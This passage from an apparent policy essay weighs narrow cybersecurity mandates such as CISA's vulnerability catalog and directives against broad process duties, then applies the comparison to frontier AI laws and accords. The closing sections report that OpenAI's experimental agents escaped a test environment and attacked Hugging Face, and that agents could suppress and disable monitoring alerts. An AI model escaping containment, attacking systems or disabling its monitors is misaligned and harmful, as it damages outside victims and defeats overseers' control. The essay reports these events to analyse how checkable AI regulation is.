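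Besides issuing the order, CISA was connecting agencies to its dashboard during the same period, and it sent them emergency directives about some of the same flaws. The 31% comes from outside scans of organizations the order didn't bind, whereas the agencies' figure may also include internal machines, in which case the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

The catalog's launch also makes the 72% harder to interpret. Most of the first entries were older flaws that agencies had six months to fix, so an agency could leave one exposed for well over 45 days without breaking any rule. After those deadlines passed in May 2022, the share of long-exposed flaws was almost bound to fall. No one required organizations outside the order to clear the same backlog. The order did cause this cleanup, but the cleanup is weak evidence of how fast agencies fix new flaws.

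CISA could run a better test with data it probably already has. In spring 2022 it lengthened the usual deadline for recent flaws from two weeks to three. If agencies pace their work by the deadline, they should have taken up to a week longer to fix flaws after the change, while fix times at other organizations stayed about the same. If agencies' fix times didn't change, the deadline mattered less than the listing.

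Even without such a test, the order probably did make agencies faster. They did better than other organizations in both CISA's data and Bitsight's, which have different owners and come from different scanners. Bitsight's estimate of 15 points is more useful because Edwards published the method and some of the underlying rates. The true effect could be smaller, since agencies are large and get help that others don't. It could also be larger, because the catalog is public and many companies follow it voluntarily, which narrows the gap.

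### Faster patching and fewer break-ins

All of this evidence is about patching, and the public data hardly address whether agencies suffer fewer break-ins as a result. Goldstein told Congress that CISA's view across 102 agencies allowed the agencies to fix flaws before intrusions occurred. That is plausible, but the figures offered in support, including the 79% fall, were about exposure rather than intrusions.

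Reducing exposure can cut the chance of a break-in by a similar proportion or by much less. For example, an agency might have 100 exposed servers and fix 79 of them. If each unfixed server has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a break-in over the year, the chance of at least one falls from 9.5% to 2.1%, nearly in proportion to exposure. If each has a 1-in-20 chance, it falls only from 99% to 66%, because attackers can still get in through any of the 21 remaining servers. Attackers who scan the whole internet for a flaw push the risk toward the second case, so fixing the last few machines matters a great deal.

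Trends in breaches don't settle the question either. In Verizon's 2026 report, attackers got in through exploited vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The share was 40% in public administration, but that category includes state, local and foreign governments as well as the federal agencies the directive covers, and the share in retail was even higher, at 42%. A share can also rise because other kinds of attack become less common. Stolen passwords, the most common entry point the year before, accounted for only 13%.

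Some break-ins happen too early for any patching rule to prevent. Qualys studied 52 prominent listed flaws for which it knew the date of the first attack. Attackers had used 26 of them before public disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. For 88% of the 52, the average organization took longer to apply the fix than attackers took to begin. Qualys concedes that its selection may lean toward high-profile flaws, which skilled attackers are most likely to have used early. The date of the first attack anywhere is also a harsh standard, since a later patch can still protect organizations that weren't among the first victims.

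Attackers who find the listed flaws fixed can also switch to an unlisted flaw or a stolen password. The extra effort should stop some groups, but the number of break-ins would fall by less than the number of exposed flaws.

To measure the effect, CISA would have to publish how many break-ins at agencies each year began with a listed flaw, and how many of those came after the deadline for fixing it. CISA has much of this information because it helps agencies respond to incidents and can see their overdue flaws. Forensic triage under BOD 26-04 should add more, since agencies will have to look for intruders on some of their most exposed machines even when nothing seems wrong. The number of known break-ins could well rise at first simply because agencies are looking for them.

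## How narrow directives compare with broader duties

The evidence on patching speed compares agencies with organizations that differ from them in size, budget and many other respects. Another comparison keeps the regulator and the agencies the same and varies the duty. Between 2015 and 2018, DHS issued a series of binding directives to about 100 civilian agencies, with no fines for noncompliance. Most directives named an exact fix, but one told agencies to correct whatever problems an assessor found in their most important systems.

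The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed five of these directives in its 2020 report. It used DHS's data on all the agencies and looked more closely at 12 that it picked at random from those spending more than $30 million a year on cybersecurity.

| Directive | Required act | Time allowed | Result | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01 (2015), critical flaws | Fix the critical flaws that DHS finds by scanning | 30 days | About 2,500 of 3,600 fixed on time over four years | DHS |
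| BOD 16-02 (2016), network devices | Apply listed fixes to certain firewalls and similar devices | 45 days | About half the devices fixed after six months, all after two years | The agencies |
| BOD 17-01 (2017), Kaspersky software | Find and remove one company's products | 90 days to begin removal | All agencies finished within seven months | The agencies |
| BOD 18-01 (2017), email and web security | Turn on named settings | 90 days to one year | Each setting 83% to 99% complete, but only 7% of agencies had done everything | DHS |
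| BOD 18-02 (2018), high-value assets | Fix the major weaknesses that an assessor finds | 30 days | 160 of 196 weaknesses missed the limit | The agencies |

All of these set deadlines and involved a written plan at some point, often as the fallback for an agency that couldn't finish on time, so none is a pure process duty. The audit therefore compares more specific duties with less specific ones, and can't show how agencies would have done without a deadline.

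### The 2015 patching directive

Before BOD 15-01, agencies had a general duty under FISMA to manage their security risks but no deadline for patching critical flaws. DHS's figures for the four years after the directive run from May to May.

| Year | Critical flaws fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Mean days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
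| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

By the second year, agencies were fixing half of these flaws within six days, well before the deadline. DHS told Congress that this was partly due to clear expectations and timelines. This is the audit's best evidence for narrow mandates, because the same agencies had recently been doing the same kind of work without a deadline.

This evidence still doesn't isolate the directive's effect. The delays of 200 to 300 days that led DHS to issue the directive were extremes, and GAO gives no average for the years before it. In October 2014, seven months before the directive, OMB also required DHS to scan agencies' public-facing systems regularly. Some agencies may have sped up simply because DHS was now telling them about flaws they hadn't noticed.

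The on-time rate also varied widely while the rule stayed the same, rising 29 percentage points in the second year and falling 24 in the fourth. DHS attributes the fall to the partial government shutdown of 2018–19, which sent home many of the staff who would have done the patching.

The shutdown probably explains much of the fall, but not all of it. It lasted 35 days, so it could have delayed fixes for flaws that DHS found during those days or in the 30 days before. If agencies had missed the deadline for every one of those flaws and fixed 85% of the rest on time, the rate for the year would have been about 70%, not 61%. This estimate assumes that DHS found flaws at an even rate through the year, and it ignores the backlog, which may have slowed staff for weeks after they returned. The precise deadline had little effect while the staff who had to meet it were off work.

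### Where agencies took longer

DHS ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software because it was worried about the Russian company's ties to Russian intelligence. The removal went smoothly, but it was a small job. Of the 12 agencies that GAO examined, ten reported that they had none of the company's products, and the other two had removed theirs by early December 2017.

Securing network devices was a much bigger job. In August 2016, DHS analysts described hacking tools that targeted firewalls and other equipment that carries an agency's traffic. A month later, BOD 16-02 required agencies to apply the analysts' fixes within 45 days. Five of the 12 agencies reported meeting that deadline. Another five sent plans and monthly updates, and finished between April 2017 and October 2018. The last two couldn't show GAO that they had finished, although DHS had reported that every agency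 was done. DHS hadn't checked, because its scans couldn't detect devices inside agencies' networks.

BOD 18-01 required agencies to encrypt connections to their websites, turn off obsolete kinds of encryption, and tell other mail systems to reject messages that faked an agency's address. By May 2019, each of these settings was in place for at least 83% of the relevant domains (internet addresses such as dhs.gov). But only six of the 83 agencies with usable data had met every requirement on every domain. Six had also done so the previous October, but three of those had since slipped and three others had taken their place. An agency can slip when it puts up a new website without the right settings. GAO gives no figures from before the directive, so its data don't show how much the directive improved compliance.

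Most of the gap between 83% and 7% arises because an agency is fully compliant only if every one of its domains is. If each domain independently has a 95% chance of meeting all the requirements, an agency with one domain has a 95% chance of full compliance and an agency with 50 domains has an 8% chance. One of the 12 agencies had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts.

Part of the gap was beyond agencies' control. More than 50 of them used email vendors that didn't let customers turn off an obsolete cipher called 3DES, so they could not comply with the order as written. DHS granted a temporary exception seven months after the deadline. Officials at the General Services Administration, which handles government purchasing, told GAO that nobody had consulted them about vendors before the directive came out. CISA avoids this problem with the KEV catalog by listing a flaw only once agencies can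 do something about it.

The worst results came from BOD 18-02, which covered high-value assets, the systems an agency needs for its main work or that hold especially valuable information. Agencies had 851 of these, and DHS was supposed to assess the 212 most critical itself, each twice every three years, or about 142 assessments a year. It completed 61 in fiscal 2018 and 73 in fiscal 2019 because it lacked staff. It also hadn't written the guidance for assessing the other 639, so nobody could begin on those.

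DHS found 196 major or critical weaknesses in the 134 assessments it completed. Agencies missed the 30-day limit for fixing 160 of them, and 75 were still open in October 2019. By these figures, agencies fixed 18% on time. DHS's performance reports put the rate at about 30%, perhaps because they covered a different period, but that was still below its 45% target.

### Harder work or vaguer work

Agencies can be slow to comply even when an order is specific. BOD 16-02 named the devices and the fixes, and agencies still took two years. CISA officials told GAO that agencies had to replace many devices their makers no longer supported, some of them essential to an agency's mission. Buying and installing a new firewall takes much longer than installing a patch.

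Difficulty also explains much of what went wrong with high-value assets. One agency expected to take more than a year to correct a weakness because it had to change the design of its network. DHS later accepted that such cases don't belong under a 30-day target. In July 2020 it split its performance measure in two, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations. DHS wanted agencies to fix 75% of serious configuration weaknesses, such as a wrong setting, within 30 days. It kept tracking structural weaknesses but stopped using them as a main measure of performance.

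The two explanations are hard to distinguish, though, because the same facts often make a task both hard and vague. Every network is different, so nobody can write the fix for a badly designed one in advance, and the fix takes a long time for the same reason. Five directives are too few to separate the two effects statistically.

The audit shows that specific duties can be hard to check, contrary to a common claim. The Kaspersky and network device orders were highly specific, yet DHS had to rely on agencies' own reports that they had complied. It could verify the patching and email directives because it could see the relevant systems from the internet. An outsider can check a specific duty only with access to where the work happens. CISA has more of that access now than it did in 2019, through the tools that feed its dashboard.

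### Two newer directives

Agencies can fail to comply even when an order is specific and needs no new equipment, so difficulty alone doesn't explain how well they do. BOD 25-01, issued in December 2024, gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt CISA's mandatory security settings for cloud email and document software. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that a review by the DHS inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline. In February 2026, 78 still hadn't adopted all the settings, which the inspector general described as no improvement, although the number had dropped by ten.

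The missing settings included basic ones, like blocking outdated login methods and requiring multifactor authentication, in which a user needs something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Enforcing these settings can be disruptive because older programs may stop working. But agencies had six months to comply, and most still had settings missing eight months after the deadline.

According to the inspector general, agencies don't always follow CISA's directives fully and on time because CISA lacks the authority to make them. The directives are formally compulsory, and DHS can press agencies that fall behind by taking the matter to their chief information officer or someone more senior. It had done this in 22 cases by the time of the 2020 audit, but it has no penalty to impose if that doesn't work.

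That is a weakness, but it can't be the whole explanation either, because agencies fix listed flaws faster than other organizations do even though CISA has no penalty for missing a catalog deadline. A listed flaw may feel more urgent because attackers have already used it, whereas a cloud setting has usually been missing for years without obvious harm. The count of failing agencies is also as strict as it was for BOD 18-01, since an agency that lacks one setting counts the same as one that lacks them all.

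BOD 26-02, the February 2026 order to replace unsupported network-edge devices, will be a better test. State-backed hackers use such devices to get into networks and stay there, according to a fact sheet from US and British agencies that IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, has published. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives the main steps:

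- Immediately: update any device that the agency can update without breaking a critical function.
- Within three months: make an inventory of the devices on CISA's list of unsupported products.
- Within a year: replace the devices whose support had already ended.
- Within 18 months: replace the rest of the unsupported devices it has identified.

GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* describes deadlines that span 24 months. This is much more realistic than the 45 days in BOD 16-02, and CISA may have learned from that earlier directive.

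BOD 26-02 is a useful test of a narrow directive because agencies already had a vaguer duty to do the same thing. SANS, a security training organization, notes that the directive aligns with OMB's policy on managing information. That policy tells agencies to phase out unsupported systems as rapidly as possible, but lets them decide how fast that is. Evidently many agencies kept the devices anyway, or CISA would have had little reason to write the directive. HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* says one of the directive's aims is to reduce "technical debt", the old technology whose replacement an organization keeps putting off.

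The work is equally hard under both duties, so if agencies replace their devices much faster now, the deadlines and reporting will be a large part of the reason. The first big deadline is in February 2027, but even then outsiders can judge the result only if CISA publishes how many of these devices agencies had at the start and how quickly they were replacing them before the directive.

### How inspectors general grade security programs

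The main alternative to narrow directives is each agency's duty under FISMA to run a security program. Much of that duty is paperwork, though the paperwork has some use. An agency needs written policies, security plans for its networks and systems, records of its tests and training, and a process for documenting how it will correct the weaknesses it finds.

The inspector general's yearly review follows a common set of questions, the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from OMB and CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general. That year's set had 20 core metrics and five supplemental ones, covering ten subject areas such as incident response and staff training, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general (EPA OIG, 2026). The auditor rates the agency at one of five levels on each metric.

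| Level | Name | Roughly what it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | The agency has no formal policy and reacts to problems as they come up |
| 2 | Defined | It has written policies but doesn't follow them consistently |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | It follows its policies but doesn't measure how well they work |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | It measures how well they work and acts on the results |
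| 5 | Optimized | It keeps improving them as threats and its own needs change |

A program normally has to reach Level 4 to count as effective. Inspectors general rated the programs at 18 of 23 large civilian agencies "not effective" in 2021 and 15 in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*.

More recent grades are mixed. The EPA's program reached Level 4 overall for fiscal 2025, with 19 of 25 metrics at that level, though the agency's inspector general still found problems with data loss prevention, suppliers and training. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration fell below the baseline in nine of ten areas that year because it didn't consistently carry out its written policies. It got the highest possible grade in the tenth area, incident response. The Internal Revenue Service improved in some areas in 2026 but was still "not effective"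 (Bracken, 2026, *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*).

The narrow directives look no better than the process duties on the same kind of count, so these grades don't prove that process duties fail. In 2022, 65% of the graded agencies didn't have an effective program. Under the narrow directives, 76% of agencies didn't have all of CISA's cloud settings in 2026, and 93% hadn't finished with email and web security in 2019. The percentages depend mainly on what counts as a pass.

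The more useful difference is that failures under a narrow directive are easier to pinpoint. If an agency falls short under BOD 18-01, DHS can name the domain and the setting. An auditor's Level 2 rating means that the agency doesn't follow its own policies consistently, which may be a more important problem but is much harder to act on quickly. The levels also depend more on method than outcome, so an agency could in principle earn a good grade for measuring its patching carefully while still patching too slowly.

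After more than a decade of grading, there is little public evidence on whether agencies with better grades suffer fewer break-ins. Comparing grades with incident reports wouldn't settle the question, because an agency with good monitoring will notice and report more incidents than one with bad monitoring, so a better program can appear to have a worse record. The reports also mix minor incidents with serious ones: the 31,107 that agencies reported in fiscal 2018 include phishing emails and lost equipment as well as serious intrusions. Serious breaches would be a fairer measure, but they are rare, and with only 23 large agencies, a few unlucky ones could obscure any pattern.

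Agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the metrics behind the grades weren't useful. ExecutiveGov reports that GAO advised OMB to improve the metrics so that they better account for risks, performance goals, staffing and agency size. The case for the grades therefore rests on the plausible assumption that an organization that knows its systems and checks its own work will be harder to attack. Narrow directives depend on a similar assumption, since nobody has published good evidence on whether they reduce break-ins.

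### Rules, standards and management plans

Legal scholars have long argued about when a regulator should spell out what people must do. The law professor Louis Kaplow gave the classic economic treatment in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves that for the driver, and later a court, to work out.

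Rules cost more to write, because someone has to study the problem first. Standards cost more to use, because everyone they apply to has to work out what they mean. So the choice depends largely on how often the same situation comes up. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S to write and s each time. With n applications, the rule is cheaper overall if

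R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S) / (s − r), provided that s is greater than r.

In an invented example, CISA needs 60 hours to establish that attackers are using a flaw and that a fix exists, and each agency then needs one hour to read the entry and see whether it applies. Without the listing, each agency would spend five hours judging the flaw for itself. The listing saves work if more than 15 agencies use the product. With 100 agencies, it takes 160 hours in total instead of 500. The agencies are also more likely to get the answer right, since CISA has information most of them don't.

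A rule about a weakness in the design of one agency's network would apply to only one case, so writing it would waste time. It makes more sense to send an assessor.

Kaplow also pointed out that a rule needn't be crude, because how detailed a law is and how much of it is settled in advance are separate matters. BOD 26-04, for example, is still a rule even though its four questions produce 16 combinations. The extra detail makes it fit the danger better than a single two-week deadline did, but also makes it harder to follow.

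Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examine the case for process duties in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They write that a regulator can require an organization to take a particular action or use a particular technology, to achieve a result, or to study its own risks and make a plan. They call the third approach management-based regulation and draw examples from food safety, chemical accidents and pollution. They advise choosing among the three based on how much the regulated organizations have in common and whether the regulator can measure the result.

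| | The regulator can measure the result | The regulator can't measure it well |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations are alike | Require an act or a result | Require an act |
| Organizations differ | Require a result | Require a management plan |

A flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog belongs toward the top left because, although agencies differ enormously, two agencies with the same vulnerable firewall need the same patch, and CISA can usually tell whether they have installed it. High-value assets belong at the bottom right because each one is different and nobody can directly measure how well a system would stand up to a skilled attacker.

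The results of the 2020 audit are weaker evidence for narrow mandates in general because DHS wrote specific orders for problems that suited them and relied on assessments for the problem that didn't. Comparing the two is like comparing two treatments when doctors gave one of them only to the sickest patients. If DHS had tried to write one exact fix for 851 high-value assets, very likely either the on-time rate would have been below 18% or agencies would have quickly applied the wrong fix.

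Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged that under management-based regulation, an organization can write a good plan and then not follow it, especially if following it costs money and the benefits go to other people. The Small Business Administration's written but unevenly applied policies are a mild example. But planning duties can still lead to real changes. The economist Lori Bennear (2007) studied American states that made factories plan how to reduce pollution, and found larger cuts in toxic releases at those factories than at ones without the duty. The states mostly didn't require factories to carry out the plans, but companies presumably carried out many of them because the planning showed them ways to save money.

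### Crowding out other security work

Even a well-chosen narrow duty could leave an agency less safe if it draws staff away from something more important. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) showed that when an employer can measure only part of a job and ties pay to that part, workers have a reason to neglect the rest. CISA's dashboard shows every overdue listed flaw, but nothing comparable shows whether anyone has reviewed the list of people with administrator passwords this year. A security chief with too few staff can expect to be questioned about an overdue flaw sooner than about a missed review, and so has a reason to fix the flaw first.

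The argument is sound, but there is little evidence that agencies actually behave this way. If BOD 22-01 had badly damaged other security work, program grades might have dropped after it came out in November 2021. Instead, the number of large agencies rated "not effective" fell from 18 to 15 in fiscal 2022, a year that fell almost entirely after the directive. This is weak evidence that other work didn't suffer, because the inspectors general changed their grading process that year and a single grade for a whole department can miss damage to parts of its security work.

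Fix times for unlisted critical flaws would make a better test. BOD 19-02 set deadlines for those on internet-facing systems both before BOD 22-01 and while it was in force, so CISA should have data from both periods. If agencies got slower with unlisted flaws as they got faster with listed ones, they were taking time from other patching to work on the catalog. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since CISA created the catalog to move effort toward the flaws that attackers use. Losses outside patching, in work such as training, backups and password management, would be more worrying, and CISA has much less data on them.

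Defenders of broad programs also argue that narrow orders work only because the programs supply the inventories and trained staff. The fourth year of BOD 15-01 supports this argument, since performance collapsed during the shutdown even though the deadline stayed in force. The reasons agencies gave GAO for missing deadlines in the other directives also support it. They included a lack of specialists and old systems that were expensive to replace. DHS responded by asking OMB to look at agencies' budgets and consider extra money, which no directive can supply.

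Staffing is still a problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's inspector general found in October 2026 that the bureau was short of staff and hadn't consistently implemented its security measures (Bracken, 2026, *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*). The bureau's chief information officer replied that the review lacked context and overlooked significant improvements. An understaffed agency gets the same three days to fix an urgent flaw as one with a large security team.

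But the dependence is only partial. The Small Business Administration received a top grade for incident response along with nine poor grades, which suggests that an agency can do one thing very well inside a weak program. Directives can also build the parts of a program that later directives need. BOD 26-02 starts with an inventory, and in 2022 CISA had already ordered agencies to search their networks for devices.

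A deadline doesn't ensure that agencies will carry out even a fairly specific duty, such as building an inventory. In December 2023, OMB told agencies to list their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) checked 22 large agencies two years after that deadline. Fifteen had made an inventory, 11 were keeping it up to date, and only seven had met all of OMB's requirements. Agencies blamed technical problems, a lack of resources and competing priorities, which may include CISA's own deadlines. GAO partly blamed OMB, which hadn't issued guidance for fiscal 2026, leaving agencies with no clear reason to put the work first and no timeline for finishing it.

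## How checkable today's AI safety obligations are

The binding safety duties on frontier developers come from California, New York and the European Union, while the White House has so far relied on voluntary measures. Most of the binding duties are process frameworks, like an agency's duty to run a security program. They contain some narrow mandates, but nearly all of those require a company to report or publish something.

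### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for "large frontier developers", those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The most concrete duty is to report a serious accident to the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". The limit is 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings. On paper this is a complete narrow mandate, with a trigger, a required action, a deadline, a document as evidence and an office to receive it.

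The trigger is much narrower than it sounds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the act limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer has to judge first.

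The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report it under California's AI law, SB 53. KQED said the break-in slipped past the law.

The main open-ended duty is to publish a safety framework. In the wording that CalMatters reproduces, the framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" matters such as national and international standards. The company chooses the approach, so a framework with weak limits could still satisfy the act if it covered every required topic.

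Once the framework is public, however, the company has to follow it and must not make materially false statements about whether it does. SB 53 therefore gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. A company could write itself a narrow mandate, such as a rule to add a particular safeguard whenever a model passes a particular test. It can rewrite that rule as long as it publishes the change within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. This is rather like letting each federal agency write its own KEV catalog, with CISA checking only that the agency followed it.

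Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that this report can be part of the system card, the document on a model's abilities and test results that companies already tend to release. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they set, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally.

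Outsiders can read the framework and the transparency report but not the rest. The California Legislature exempted the confidential reports from the state's Public Records Act, presumably to protect trade secrets and security details. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies.

### New York's RAISE Act

When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected in a memo that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring the act close to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

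The amendments to New York's RAISE Act made it clearer which companies have the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they replaced a test based on computing with one based on revenue. The threshold is $500 million, the same as California's.

New York's amendments did less to specify what those companies must do. The law firm Davis Polk summarizes the central duty as a requirement to "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks, which is as open-ended as California's version. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban applied to the model itself rather than to documents about it, but nobody could have checked compliance without first settling what "unreasonable" meant. California's law, on which New York based the amendments,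 contains no such ban.

New York defines incident reports more tightly than California does. A developer has 72 hours to file one, rather than 15 days. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement describing the critical safety incident". The state attorney general can enforce the act, but private citizens can't sue under it.

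The amended act lets New York's Department of Financial Services write further rules, which could turn some of the open-ended duties into specific ones without going back to the legislature. CISA does something similar each time it adds a flaw to the catalog, though companies could challenge New York's rules in court.

Federal law could still override both states. In November 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general in opposing a provision in the annual defense bill that would have preempted state AI laws. Congress left the provision out. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review notes. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law, but it can't repeal one. By early December 2026, no federal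 statute seems to have displaced either state's act.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers one way to do this, mainly in its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it complies with the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

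The code's incident deadlines depend on the harm. If a model was involved in "a serious cybersecurity breach", the company must send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The company has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

This trigger is wider than California's because a cyberattack counts even if nobody is hurt. A break-in like July's would seem to qualify, but a company could argue that an experimental model it hasn't put on the market falls outside the AI Act.

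The chapter's open-ended duty requires companies to have a framework that will "ensure the systemic risks stemming from their models are acceptable". FISMA also uses "acceptable" to describe an agency's security risks, and the word causes the same difficulty here because each company sets the criteria for acceptable risk and then decides whether its model meets them.

Still, the code goes further than either state law in two ways. Signatories agree not to go ahead with developing or releasing a model if they find the risks unacceptable. They also have to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

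### The White House order and accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed two documents about AI. One, an executive order, contains no safety duty. It directs federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The other document, a one-page accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about safety. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it too. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to adopt:

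- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Three of the four layers check compliance, which is unusual, but the accord gives them little to check against because it sets no deadlines and lets each company design its own controls. The commitment to keep models from hacking is fairly specific, but it has no test and no consequence for failure. Trump called the accord "morally binding", conceding that it isn't legally binding.

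Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects that the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI leaves companies free to define "the scope and scale of their own oversight" (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

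### The duties side by side

The table applies the five parts of a narrow mandate to the main duties.

| Duty | Trigger | Required act | Deadline | Evidence | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: transparency report | Release of a new frontier model | Publish its uses, limits and, for large developers, risk assessments | Day of release | The published report | Anyone, then the attorney general |
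| SB 53: incident report | A critical safety incident, usually with deaths or injuries | Tell the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | A confidential report | That office |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | The calendar | Send a summary of assessed catastrophic risks | Every three months, or as the company arranges | A confidential summary | The same office |
| SB 53: own framework | Whatever the company wrote | Whatever the company wrote | Whatever the company wrote | Mostly internal records | The attorney general |
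| RAISE Act: incident report (from 2027) | Much as in California | Report the incident to the state | 72 hours | A dated report with reasons | The state |
| EU code: incident report | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Tell the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | An initial report, then updates | The AI Office |
| EU code: acceptable risk | A decision to develop or release a model | Go ahead only if the risks are "acceptable" | Before going ahead | A report on the model | The company, often outside evaluators, then the AI Office |
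| Accord: four layers | None; the commitment is continuous | Run controls and have others audit them | None | Audit findings, which can stay private | An auditor the company engages, and its board |

Five of the eight duties concern reporting or publication, and only these have clear acts and deadlines. The other three concern how safe the model is or how carefully the company handles it, and for each of these the company writes the standard it has to meet.

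An outsider with no special access can fully verify only that a company has published its documents. If a developer releases a model without a transparency report, anyone can see that the same day. Outsiders can also test a released model and compare the results with what the company wrote about it, but they can't test a model still in development, such as the experimental one that escaped in July.

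The incident reports have deadlines, but compliance is hard to check. CISA can scan an agency's public servers regardless of what the agency reports, but the Office of Emergency Services has no equivalent. If a company files nothing, the office can't easily tell whether nothing happened, something happened that fell short of the definition, or the company broke the law. Members of the public can also file reports, which helps when an incident has an outside victim who knows which company's model was responsible. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

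Legislators had reason to leave these duties open-ended. Frontier AI fits Coglianese and Lazer's case for management plans, because nobody can yet measure a model's safety the way a scanner reads a version number, and developers know far more about their models than any state office does. But a planning duty works only if somebody can find out whether the company followed its plan, and SB 53 gives no regulator a routine way to check.

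### Enforcement so far

California doesn't seem to have penalized any company under SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. An early complaint showed how hard it can be to apply the act's requirement that companies follow their own safety frameworks. Soon after the act took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk "High", but replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

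Outsiders could make the accusation only because the framework was public, which is a real benefit of the publication duty. But the argument was then about what OpenAI had meant by its own words. Agencies rarely have that argument with CISA, which writes the catalog itself.

The largest case so far relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the July attack and other incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Neither that article nor Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) mentions SB 53.

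Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical report it published, an independent report it commissioned, and its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

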